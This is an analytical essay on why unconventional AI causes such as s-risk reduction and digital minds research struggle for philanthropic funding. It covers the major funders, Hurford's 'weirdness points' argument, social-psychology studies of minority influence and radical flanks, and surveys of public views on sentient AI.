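# Why unconventional AI causes go unfunded: reputation, donor withdrawal, secrecy and timing

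## What an unconventional AI cause is and who decides whether it gets money

An unconventional AI cause is an AI-related problem that most funders and experts find strange or premature when someone proposes funding it. A current example is the possibility that AI systems could suffer. Work on such causes seldom earns revenue, and public research agencies tend to prefer questions that established disciplines already recognise. The work therefore depends heavily on private philanthropy, and within philanthropy on a small number of very rich people and the organisations that advise them. Whether anyone does it can depend on how a few people react to an idea that sounds odd.

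Those reactions change with time. Around 2005, preventing advanced AI from killing everyone was an unconventional cause, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that began in 2000, was one of very few organisations working on it. The cause was still unconventional in 2015, when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, entered the field. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the subject was then "almost entirely neglected by other grantmakers". By 2023 many leading AI researchers had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In July 2026, according to the news site Observer, Open Philanthropy (by then called Coefficient Giving) committed up to $160 million to a single new nonprofit, Resolution, for research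 on aligning AI systems with human interests. The evidence had changed as well as the reactions, since AI systems had become far more capable.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance a future in which enormous numbers of artificial minds suffer. Reducing s-risks is still an unconventional cause. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses on s-risks. That was about 0.6 percent of the round's $34.33 million. This is a rough measure, since it is one grant from one funder and a small group may ask for little.

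Digital minds are AI systems that might be conscious or have morally relevant interests, and the phrase also names the research area that studies them. The area's status as an unconventional cause is changing. In 2025 three funders (Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund) jointly invited applications through Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of up to $150,000 a year. Longview wanted applicants who understood how digital minds bear on catastrophic risk from AI, and it was less likely to fund philosophy of mind with no link to practical questions. So a cause can be fundable in one form and remain unconventional in another. Even vetted projects could lack funding. After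 the 2025 consortium closed, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* still had about $2.5 million of them without a donor.

### How money reaches the work

The largest fortune in this field belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their private foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion in November 2025, and the couple has given away more than $5 billion so far, according to Observer. They rely on Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, instead of running a traditional grantmaking operation through the foundation. Coefficient Giving is a grant adviser, which means it finds and recommends grants while the donor keeps the final say.

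The donors have used that final say more often in some periods than in others. Berger writes that in the earliest days approval meant an email to Tuna. Later, staff made many decisions alone. By 2024 the couple had become more involved again, and some decisions that staff would recently have made alone now reflected the donors' views, although Berger expected the couple to keep deferring to staff to a large degree. An unconventional cause therefore needs both a program officer who thinks the work is good and donors who are willing to stand behind it.

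Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and housing reform, so its overall budget is a poor guide to what an AI cause can expect. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical AI safety, roughly research on making AI systems behave as people intend, received $157 million in 2025 across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. The $157 million excludes Coefficient's other AI work, such as policy, and is more than four times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round.

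That fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a kind of regranting, in which a donor lets other people make much of the choice of grantees. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025. For each application, an evaluator wrote a marginal utility function, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already had. An evaluator might think an organisation's first $100,000 vital and its next $100,000 nearly useless. Tallinn wrote similar functions for how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software used both sets of functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could then adjust the results.

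The procedure allows for minority opinions. The evaluators were divided into three tracks, and AI Safety Camp's entire $200,000 recommendation came from the three-member Freedom Track, while the six-member Main Track recommended nothing for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, also got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track. A committee that needed broad agreement would probably have given both of them less. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who have first won an early award called a Speculation Grant.

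Longview Philanthropy advises donors who don't want to hire their own staff. Its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* describes tailored recommendations for people who give more than $1 million a year. Longview also runs pooled funds, in which its own grantmakers choose the recipients. The largest with published figures, the *Frontier AI Fund*, raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations. Donors who give over $100,000 can join such private funds. Longview sends the funds' reports only to donors, which it says lets the funds support riskier or confidential projects. This could suit a donor who wants to support an unconventional idea without defending it in public.

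Small donors can give directly to a research group or to a public fund such as Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 that fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690. The total was less than the upper end of the range for one digital minds grant. A person who gives $690 has little reputation at stake and could back almost anything, but donors to such a fund leave the choice to the same professional grantmakers who advise the rich.

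| Body | Whose money | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Good Ventures; over $200 million from other donors | Over $1 billion in 2025, all causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors, plus the public fund | Over $50 million in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $34.33 million recommended in 2025 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million for 2026, with announcements through the autumn. Berger expects the AI boom to bring in a wave of new donors. The organisations in the table are less separate than they look. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended about $15.2 million for Longview's operating costs, so an applicant who is rejected by Coefficient and turns to Longview is not approaching an entirely independent institution, even if Longview's clients make their own decisions.

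### Why a cause may have no money

Sometimes nobody has proposed the work in a form that a funder could pay for. Coefficient Giving reports that a shortage of talent and strategic clarity held back its AI safety funding at first. It also reports that many of its best grants in all fields became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. Longview Philanthropy likewise says the main bottleneck in digital minds is the small number of people in the field.

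In other cases a proposal exists, but people who examine it find it weak. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, a commenter on Longview Philanthropy's account of its 2025 giving endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund. The commenter expected unfocused recruitment of people who would ask whether today's AIs are conscious, and thought the important question was which minds would exist in vast numbers in the far future. The commenter held this view weakly and admitted to not having looked closely. The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was his goal too, and that broad research and field-building were among the best ways to serve it. They disagreed about whether the money would do any good, and embarrassment played no part in the exchange. A donor who agreed with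 the commenter would be rejecting the fund on its merits.

A donor may also decline work that an evaluator thinks promising because being associated with it would do the donor too much harm. Good Ventures' withdrawal from digital minds and several other areas in 2024 is a prominent example. Communications staff at Coefficient Giving advise grantmakers on such risks when they are considering a grant. The harm can also reach people who were not involved. Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford that became a symbol of hypocrisy and that critics could parody as a castle for effective altruists. Berger concluded that he should have objected, because the purchase damaged the reputation of many people who had nothing to do with it. He proposed a higher bar for grants that might look irresponsible and hurt the wider community. Although buying an expensive building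 is not a strange idea, that bar could exclude strange ideas as well. Berger also warned that worry about reputation can paralyse an organisation.

A funder may also accept that a problem is real but think it is too early to spend money on it, and sometimes that is right. Coefficient more than tripled its technical safety giving in 2025, partly because more capable AI systems had made experiments easier. It thought the field had until then been short of useful research approaches, and extra money does less to fix that.

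Unconventional AI causes face a real obstacle only when a funder sees possible merit in an idea but holds back, either because being associated with it could hurt them or because they think it is too early. An idea that nobody has proposed needs a proposer, and a weak idea should stay unfunded. In practice, funders refuse for a mix of these reasons, and applicants often can't tell which one decided the matter. Funders may also say "too early" to be polite about a proposal they think is bad.

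### What a lack of money can show

Advocates of a neglected cause can reasonably treat the neglect as a point in its favour, but only if somebody has already established that the problem matters and that money can help. Coefficient looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, because the first dollars in an empty field should achieve more than the last dollars in a crowded one. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that virtually no funding in an area "can be a sign of great promise but also great uncertainty".

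The larger difficulty is that most strange proposals are weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders receive 1,000 strange proposals and that 50 of them are good. The funders are timid, and fear of embarrassment leads them to refuse 40 of the 50. They also refuse 900 of the 950 weak ones. The chance that a given unfunded proposal is good is then

P(good | unfunded) = 40 / (40 + 900) ≈ 4.3%.

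Before anyone knew the funders' decision, the chance that the proposal was good was 5 percent. The refusal is therefore slight evidence against it, even though the funders in this example have blocked four fifths of all good proposals. An advocate can be right that the system loses valuable ideas and still be wrong to conclude that any particular rejected idea is one of them. The refusal counts against the proposal only because these funders refuse weak proposals at a higher rate than good ones. If timidity made them refuse good proposals at a higher rate, a refusal would be evidence in a proposal's favour. The 5 percent is also a guess, since funders do not usually publish counts of the proposals they reject.

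Lead poisoning is a useful comparison because it was underfunded even though nobody finds it strange. An estimated one in two children in low- and middle-income countries has a blood lead level above the point at which the World Health Organization recommends action. Open Philanthropy found that philanthropic and aid funding for the problem was less than a two-hundredth of the funding for malaria, even though lead's estimated death toll was higher. Berger acknowledges that his own organisation was slow to act. It had considered the cause since 2019 and commissioned a report that appeared in 2021, then took another two and a half years to start in earnest, making three lead-related grants in between. At one point the staff thought another funder was handling the problem, and later they waited for more studies and a budget decision. An outsider might well have attributed the same delay to fear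 of ridicule if the subject had been machine consciousness.

Some apparent neglect also comes from incomplete public records, which can make a funded cause look unfunded. Open Philanthropy's public grants database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and Longview doesn't publish the reports of its private funds.

Success stories are also limited evidence that caution blocks good causes. In 2019 Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That early bet succeeded, but the example comes from a chief executive's letter about the value of early bets, and someone writing such a letter has little reason to dwell on the odd-looking projects that failed. Stronger evidence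 would be a funder on record as refusing work it thought valuable, or a second funder who took on the rejected projects and got results.

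## Why advocates ration their strange ideas: the "weirdness points" argument

Some advocates don't bring their strangest ideas to funders. They often justify this with "weirdness points", the idea that a person or group can make only a few strange claims before listeners stop taking them seriously. On this view, a researcher who wants money for work on extinction risk from AI should hesitate to also tell the donor that chatbots might suffer.

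People in the effective altruism movement were already using the phrase "weirdness points" when Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) looked for a definitive post on the concept and couldn't find one. Hurford then wrote *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014), which later discussions usually start from.

### The argument and its advice

Hurford grants that weirdness is valuable, since the movements that ended slavery and created democracy needed people willing to hold views most of their society found odd. But he argues that strange opinions also make a person less persuasive, for three psychological reasons. People tend to disbelieve a claim that sounds absurd, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming. They also take other people's beliefs as a guide to what is true (social proof), so they are less likely to accept a claim that few others believe. The third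 reason is the halo effect, in which one trait affects people's judgement of everything else about a person. Someone who hears a friend defend cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) may trust the friend less about charity.

The halo effect can also help an advocate, because one odd belief will sound more reasonable from a speaker who is ordinary in most respects. Hurford therefore suggests that people treat weirdness as a limited currency and spend it where it does the most good.

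Hurford therefore advises advocates to choose one unconventional cause and push it. Someone who urges friends to give half their income to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go vegan, sign up for cryonics and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, and would probably do better with just one of these. On other issues, the advocate can support a milder policy that is almost as good, such as reforming a tax credit for low earners instead of introducing a universal basic income. Hurford also recommends dressing conventionally, because looking odd uses up some weirdness points.

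He applied the same reasoning to organisations. He wrote that effective altruism might separate some of its causes, for example by leaving AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and not discussing it much at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. AI risk now attracts large grants, but in 2014 it was one of the strange ideas that advocates considered rationing.

Hurford doubted the evidence from the start and offered the central claim, that one strange idea succeeds where four fail, as a hypothesis. He described himself as skeptical, said he hadn't spent much time developing the idea, and asked for a literature review and market research on how weird people find each belief.

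Social proof has decent experimental support. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) describes a field experiment at Ohio State University in which 1,008 people signed their names under "yes" or "no" to questions about whether local newspapers were adequate. The researchers had filled in some signatures beforehand. One earlier signature led 20 percent of the people who would otherwise have disagreed to sign on the same side. More signatures moved more people, but the effect grew only as about the cube root of the number of signatures, so eight would have roughly twice the effect of one.

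However, this experiment doesn't test the claim that Hurford's budget argument most depends on, which is that a second unpopular opinion makes people less willing to listen to the first. Social proof explains only why one unpopular opinion is hard to spread.

### Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit

A commenter on the post pointed out that social psychologists already had a term for something very similar, "idiosyncrasy credit", and Hurford added it to the text. It refers to the tolerance a group grants a member who has earned its trust. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, defined it as how far someone may deviate from the group's common expectations before the group applies sanctions.

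Hollander wanted to explain why leaders seem to conform closely to their group's norms and yet are also the people who change them. He proposed that new members build up credit by conforming and being visibly good at what the group does, and can later use it to depart from the norms. Personal qualities and status outside the group also add credit, while poor performance and odd behaviour reduce it. When a person has no credit left, the group no longer regards them as a member.

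People have separate credit with each group they belong to. In Hollander's examples, from the United States of the 1950s, publicly supporting communism would very quickly use up most people's credit with society at large, while a student might get into comparable trouble with his fraternity by growing a beard. He also thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation.

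In 1960 Hollander published an experiment on the timing of nonconformity. Groups of male students made a series of decisions with a man who was secretly working for the experimenter. He was unusually good at the task in every group, but he broke the group's procedural rules at different points in the session. The groups accepted more of his suggestions when he conformed first and broke the rules later than when he broke them from the beginning.

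This supports conforming first, but only for someone whose competence is obvious. The students could see during the session that the confederate's suggestions were good. People who argue that AI systems may have morally relevant interests cannot show that they are right that quickly, and perhaps never can. The confederate also broke rules of procedure, and a group may forgive an interruption more easily than a belief it finds ridiculous.

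Hollander's theory also gives less support to rationing than the comparison with a budget suggests. His credit can rise as well as fall, whereas the points in Hurford's title are a set amount. Hollander even argues that a cautious leader can lose status if the group expects innovation. A research institute that donors fund for its original ideas may be in that position. Hollander admitted that his theory is a simplification, since a group's members rarely share a single view of anyone, and he did not claim that credit changes in simple proportion to behaviour.

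### Influence without credit

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that people with no status and few allies could still change minds if they kept to their position. His best-known test of this, run with two colleagues in 1969, used blue slides that differed only in brightness. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the design and results. Each group had four real participants and two confederates, and everyone first took a colour test so that the participants knew the others had normal vision. The confederates called every slide green in one condition, while in another they said green on two thirds of the trials and blue on the rest.

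Participants answered "green" 8.42 percent of the time with the consistent confederates and 1.25 percent of the time with the inconsistent ones. The second figure did not differ significantly from the 0.25 percent in a control group without confederates. So two people who were plainly wrong, and had done nothing to earn credit, shifted about one answer in twelve, but only when they were consistent.

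Moscovici and a colleague repeated the experiment in 1976 and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants. Participants answered "green" 40.16 percent of the time when facing a consistent majority and 10.07 percent when facing a consistent minority. They also took a separate test of where blue ends and green begins, and only those who had faced a consistent minority differed from the control group. Moscovici concluded that majorities mostly obtain outward agreement, while minorities can change what people think in private.

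Later work has challenged parts of that conclusion. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested whether perception itself changed by asking participants about the afterimage they saw once a slide had disappeared. Other researchers found the same shift whether the odd answer came from a majority or a minority, and Butera and colleagues report that the most likely cause was closer attention to the slide after hearing a surprising answer. A 1994 meta-analysis found that minorities generally have more influence on private and indirect measures than on open agreement, but it did not find that majorities obtain only outward agreement. If the finding about minorities carries over to unconventional AI causes, advocates may be persuading more people than they realize, because some listeners change their minds without saying so.

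Butera and colleagues describe two other findings that bear on how an advocate should behave. In one experiment, the experimenters told some participants that the task involved optical illusions. The minority then had no influence, presumably because the participants had an easy explanation for why it was wrong. A claim about machine consciousness could fail in a similar way if listeners think that a fluent chatbot has fooled the speaker. In a series of studies on political topics, groups that phrased an unpopular position flexibly won more open agreement than groups that phrased it rigidly, although people found both equally consistent.

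Moscovici's confederates repeated one strange claim and never added a second. His results are therefore a reason to keep defending a claim that meets resistance, but they don't show whether it is wise to take on another. A commenter on Hurford's post likewise thought that people who abandon their weird positions damage their credibility, because they appear to advance silly ideas and then retract them.

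### A fixed budget or a listener who updates

Hurford's metaphor, taken literally, gives a simple model. A speaker has a fixed number of weirdness points, each strange claim uses some of them, and listeners stop listening when the points run out. The best strategy is to choose the set of claims that does the most good within that limit. The model is easy to use, but it doesn't explain why listeners react badly to strange claims.

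One plausible reason is that the listener is trying to work out whether the speaker is reliable, and strange claims are evidence about that. Suppose that a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the speaker is reliable and a 50 percent chance that the speaker is a crank. A reliable person makes any given strange claim with probability 0.1, because reliable people sometimes discover odd truths. A crank makes it with probability 0.3. These numbers are invented. After one strange claim, Bayes' rule gives

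P(reliable | one claim) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%.

If the speaker makes a second strange claim, and the claims are independent for each type of speaker, the calculation becomes

P(reliable | two claims) = (0.5 × 0.1²) / (0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.005 / 0.05 = 10%.

So far this resembles a budget, since each claim lowers the listener's trust in the speaker. The models differ once the listener finds out whether a claim was true. Suppose that 60 percent of reliable people's strange claims prove right, against 10 percent of cranks'. A claim that proves right then multiplies the odds that the speaker is reliable by six.

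| What the listener knows | Odds, reliable to crank | Belief that the speaker is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One strange claim | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Two strange claims | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One claim, which proved wrong | 4 to 27 | 13% |
| One claim, which proved right | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two claims, one proved right, one still open | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Two claims, both proved right | 4 to 1 | 80% |

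A speaker whose single strange claim proves right ends up more trusted than before, which couldn't happen if weirdness points were a fixed budget. Someone who expects to be right, and to live long enough for others to see it, may gain by making several strange claims early.

The updating model also reproduces some of what Hollander described. If the listener thinks a speaker is 95 percent likely to be reliable, one strange claim reduces this to 86 percent and a second to 68 percent, so an established speaker can make more strange claims than a stranger and still be trusted. Conforming also helps, because when an unknown speaker passes up a chance to make a strange claim, the listener's belief that they are reliable rises from 50 to 56 percent.

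Assuming that strange beliefs are independent probably leads us to overestimate how much a second one hurts an advocate's credibility, because such beliefs often share a premise. Someone who thinks that AI systems will become extremely capable has a reason to worry both about losing control of them and about how people will treat them. A listener who understands the connection learns little more about the speaker from the second worry, but other listeners will see two separate oddities. This suggests that an advocate with two strange ideas should explain how they connect.

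For many AI causes, however, the rows of the table in which a claim proves right don't apply yet. Nobody knows what observation would show that a present-day AI system is conscious, and the worst risks of astronomical suffering lie far in the future. A grant application takes months, which is too short a time for such claims to be proved right. During those months each strange claim can only lower trust, so a fixed budget of weirdness points is a reasonable approximation.

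### Objections to rationing

Many readers of Hurford's post disputed the word "set", arguing that people can earn more tolerance, for instance by being successful or useful. Hurford accepted this and said he had meant the advice for advocacy, particularly by ordinary members of the movement talking to their friends. He thought supporters such as Jaan Tallinn have more freedom to express strange ideas because anyone can verify their achievements.

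The essayist Gwern Branwen suggests in *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well* that writers can earn credit through polish and prestigious affiliations. He mainly compares the philosopher Nick Bostrom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who wrote about many of the same ideas. Bostrom had a post at Oxford, while Yudkowsky wrote in a more unusual style, and playwrights and YouTubers mocked only Yudkowsky. Gwern concludes that the stranger the content, the more conventional the form should be. The comparison can't separate the effect of style from that of Oxford's prestige, and Gwern acknowledges that readers may simply dislike minority theories. Even if he is right, this kind of credit takes years to acquire, and a new research area may have no well-placed professor to provide it.

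How much a strange claim hurts an advocate's credibility also depends on who hears it. One commenter on Hurford's post could easily discuss open borders with students but could not bring up cryonics with Christian friends. Others argued that some influential people look for unorthodox beliefs and listen more closely to those who hold them. In the updating model, such a listener thinks that reliable people make the strange claim more often than cranks do. If a reliable person would make the claim with probability 0.3 and a crank with probability 0.1, hearing it once raises the listener's belief that the speaker is reliable from 50 to 75 percent.

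This probably matters a great deal in philanthropy, where the public's opinion of an idea need not decide whether it gets funded. A speaker who hides their strangest idea from a donor of that kind may be hiding what the donor would find most attractive. But a donor can find an idea convincing and still worry about what other people will think of the grant.

One critic raised a problem of honesty, telling Hurford that people who make their ideas palatable can lose track of what is true. Hurford told critics that the advice concerns what to promote, and that an advocate can be radical about one core idea and more ordinary about the rest. That is a fair reply as long as the advocate answers truthfully when asked. It fails if rationing turns into denial, because concealing a belief, if a donor discovers it, reflects worse on a grantee than holding odd views.

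Another commenter objected that "weird" lumps together several judgements. Listeners may think that a speaker is unprofessional, forms beliefs in an untrustworthy way, or makes unrealistic demands. Each problem has its own remedy, and speaking less about strange ideas is often the wrong one. If a funder doubts that a digital minds researcher reasons carefully, the researcher could say how uncertain they are and what evidence would change their mind. Hurford replied that this analysis was worth adopting in place of his own.

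Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, drew a related distinction in her 2021 essay *"PR" Is Corrosive; "Reputation" Is Not*. In Salamon's sense, people protect a reputation by keeping to definite standards they want to be known for, such as telling the truth and honouring agreements, while people who worry about "PR" try to avoid whatever might upset anyone. People can tell whether they have met such standards, but anyone worried about PR has to keep imagining how various audiences might react, and can always imagine one that would object.

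A researcher who cares about reputation in Salamon's sense can say that some AI systems might have interests, provided that the claim is careful and they believe it, while one who cares about PR will probably keep quiet. The distinction doesn't remove the problem Hurford had in mind, because a listener may still think less of someone who has met every reasonable standard. But it does help separate a considered decision about which idea to promote from a general fear of sounding odd, which can itself do harm. One commenter who had always been seen as odd wrote that the idea of weirdness points made them feel that every weird thing they did made the world worse, and left them more afraid to do anything.

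### How individual caution silences a field

Each advocate rations to protect their own credibility, but together they can unintentionally mislead donors about how much support a cause has. Imagine 100 AI researchers who think extinction risk and digital minds both deserve funding. Ninety-five rank extinction risk first and five rank digital minds first. If each promotes only their first choice, a donor who listens to all of them hears 95 argue for extinction risk and five for digital minds, although all 100 support both. If none of them ranked digital minds first, the donor would hear nothing about it and might conclude that serious people had considered the idea and rejected it.

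Hurford's suggestion of leaving AI risk to a specialised institute partly answers this, since the institute would keep speaking. But that only works for causes that already have such an institute. It also makes the institute look isolated, so social proof works against it. In Latane and Wolf's account, the first signature had more effect than any later one, so an advocate who stays silent about a cause with no public supporters withholds the most useful endorsement it could get.

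By 2022 Hurford had changed his mind. He wrote that effective altruism had gained enough credibility to be weird, and that its weirdness was an asset because it drew attention to ideas that would otherwise be disregarded, such as AI risk and digital sentience. He was no longer sure that the original post had done more good than harm.

Rationing can also make a strange claim more damaging for the next person who makes it. In the earlier example, reliable people made the claim with probability 0.1 and cranks with probability 0.3. Suppose reliable people become cautious and their probability falls to 0.02, while the cranks' stays the same. A listener who knows this, and who starts out 50 percent sure that an unknown speaker is reliable, will be only about 6 percent sure after hearing the claim once, compared with 25 percent before reliable people became cautious. If the listener started out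 95 percent sure, they will end up 56 percent sure. The listener's low opinion of those who still make the claim is accurate, and reliable people now have a stronger reason to stay silent than they did at the start.

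## Does a strange cause harm the respectable causes near it?

The argument about weirdness points concerns what happens to the person who makes a strange claim. Some funders worry more broadly that a strange idea will damage other people's work through reputational spillover, a change in how people judge one cause because of its association with another. A funder of AI safety research might turn down good work on digital minds for fear that newspapers would then present AI safety as a worry about robots with feelings.

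### What has to go wrong

A strange cause harms a respectable one only if people whose opinion matters hear about the strange cause, dislike it and connect it with the respectable one, perhaps because the same donor pays for both or because the subjects sound alike. Their dislike then has to spread to the respectable cause, which it may not, since a moderate group can look better beside an extreme one. Finally, the respectable cause has to lose something it needs, such as money, votes or recruits. Refusing to fund the strange cause prevents this harm only if the connection depended on the funder's money, and a journalist can link digital minds to AI safety no matter who pays for the research.

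Spillover affects only people who hear about the strange cause and connect it with the respectable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of voters hear about digital minds research, that 30 percent of those connect it with AI safety, and that this group lowers its support for AI safety by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Average support then falls by 0.10 × 0.30 × 5 = 0.15 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Among legislative staff who work on AI, 60 percent might hear about the research and 80 percent of those might make the connection, so the same 5-point drop would lower average support by 2.4 points. Spillover could therefore be negligible among the public, the group most of the evidence covers, and still matter among the few people who draft laws or approve grants.

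### Moderates beside radicals

Researchers who study social movements have long disagreed about whether a "radical flank", a group more extreme than the rest of its movement, helps or hurts the moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. Everyone read the same description of the moderate group, but the first group's goals and tactics varied. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its activists either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence. The second experiment used the same design with 1,656 people and two climate groups.

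Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates. Average support for them was 5.25 instead of 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and 73.15 instead of 69.31 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both differences are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. A random participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a random participant from the other condition about 54 percent of the time. Participants apparently found the moderates less radical by comparison and identified with them more.

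But an unconventional AI cause usually has a strange agenda and ordinary tactics. Digital minds researchers, for example, publish papers and hold workshops. The results for a radical agenda are therefore more relevant. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 2.53 when its agenda was radical and 4.46 when it was moderate. The first group's radical agenda did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a radical agenda is unlikely to have reduced support for the moderate group by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

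Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues think favours contrast. If weeks had passed, people might have remembered only that animal rights activists are extreme. The climate experiment also gave a hint of negative spillover, because the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative after the researchers accounted for how much support participants thought the moderates had from other people. No one in the experiments tried to link the two groups, as a hostile politician would. Most importantly for AI, both groups belonged to the same movement, whereas digital minds and AI safety are more like neighbouring movements. Simpson and colleagues leave open whether a radical group affects a neighbouring movement.

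Other studies of protest have mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests, one over sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and one against fracking in the United States (455 participants). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British study and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six earlier experiments in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Simpson and colleagues looked for that kind of damage, but found that radical tactics made no difference to participants' answers about eating less meat or about climate policy.

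None of these experiments measured donations. A 1984 study by the sociologist Herbert Haines examined the funding of American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970, and found that moderate groups received more money as radical ones became prominent. That is encouraging, but the country was changing in many other ways during those years, so it is hard to isolate the radicals' effect from historical records.

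### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Within AI, extinction risk is the cause most often accused of harming nearby causes. The essay *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. On this view, talk of speculative dangers takes attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs.

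Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have that effect in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI. Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

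The effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group, were as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A distraction effect would appear as a negative number. The only negative result was a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and which disappeared in the repeat. Of the six results, only the 0.18-point rise clearly remained significant after the correction. Participants in every condition still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

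These experiments are decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about spillover, because they measured how worried people were about various outcomes, not what people thought of the researchers who study them. A reader could remain worried about biased algorithms and also decide that people who work on AI risk are cranks. The experiments also can't show whether years of coverage would use up politicians' limited time. And extinction risk was no longer a very strange concern in 2024, since leading scientists had publicly endorsed it in 2023.

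Hoes and Gilardi's sample may also not represent the general public, because they recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for payment. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared 1,510 Prolific users with a more representative sample of 1,099 Americans and found significant differences on 82 percent of their questions. The Prolific users saw less risk from AI and had less moral concern for it. These differences don't invalidate a randomised experiment, in which every group comes from the same pool, but the general public might react more or less strongly to the same headlines.

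Climate researchers have studied a similar worry, that learning about solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) would weaken support for cutting emissions. Some experiments on climate technologies gave grounds for that worry, while others suggested that hearing about them strengthens support by showing people how serious the problem is. The direction of the effect may differ between pairs of causes.

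### What the public makes of AI that can feel

Moral concern for AI may strike the public as less bizarre than funders expect. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys by the Sentience Institute, which studies how societies extend moral concern. In 2023, 38 percent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI able to have good and bad experiences. In 2024, 17 percent of the representative sample thought sentient AI already existed, and 66 percent supported a ban on developing it. People might support a ban to protect the machines or to protect themselves, so the 66 percent are not all potential supporters of digital minds research. But the answers don't suggest that the public finds the subject absurd.

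However, concern for such systems is shallow. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Both groups gave far less support to protecting the welfare of AI that could experience the world than to protecting animals or the environment. Their support was closer to what they would give businesses. The median member of the public thought there was a 5 percent chance that such AI already existed and a 30 percent chance that it would exist by 2034. The researchers' medians were 1 and 25 percent. Many people would therefore agree with a critic who mocks a grant for AI welfare and says the money should go elsewhere, even though few of them could rule out such AI ever existing.

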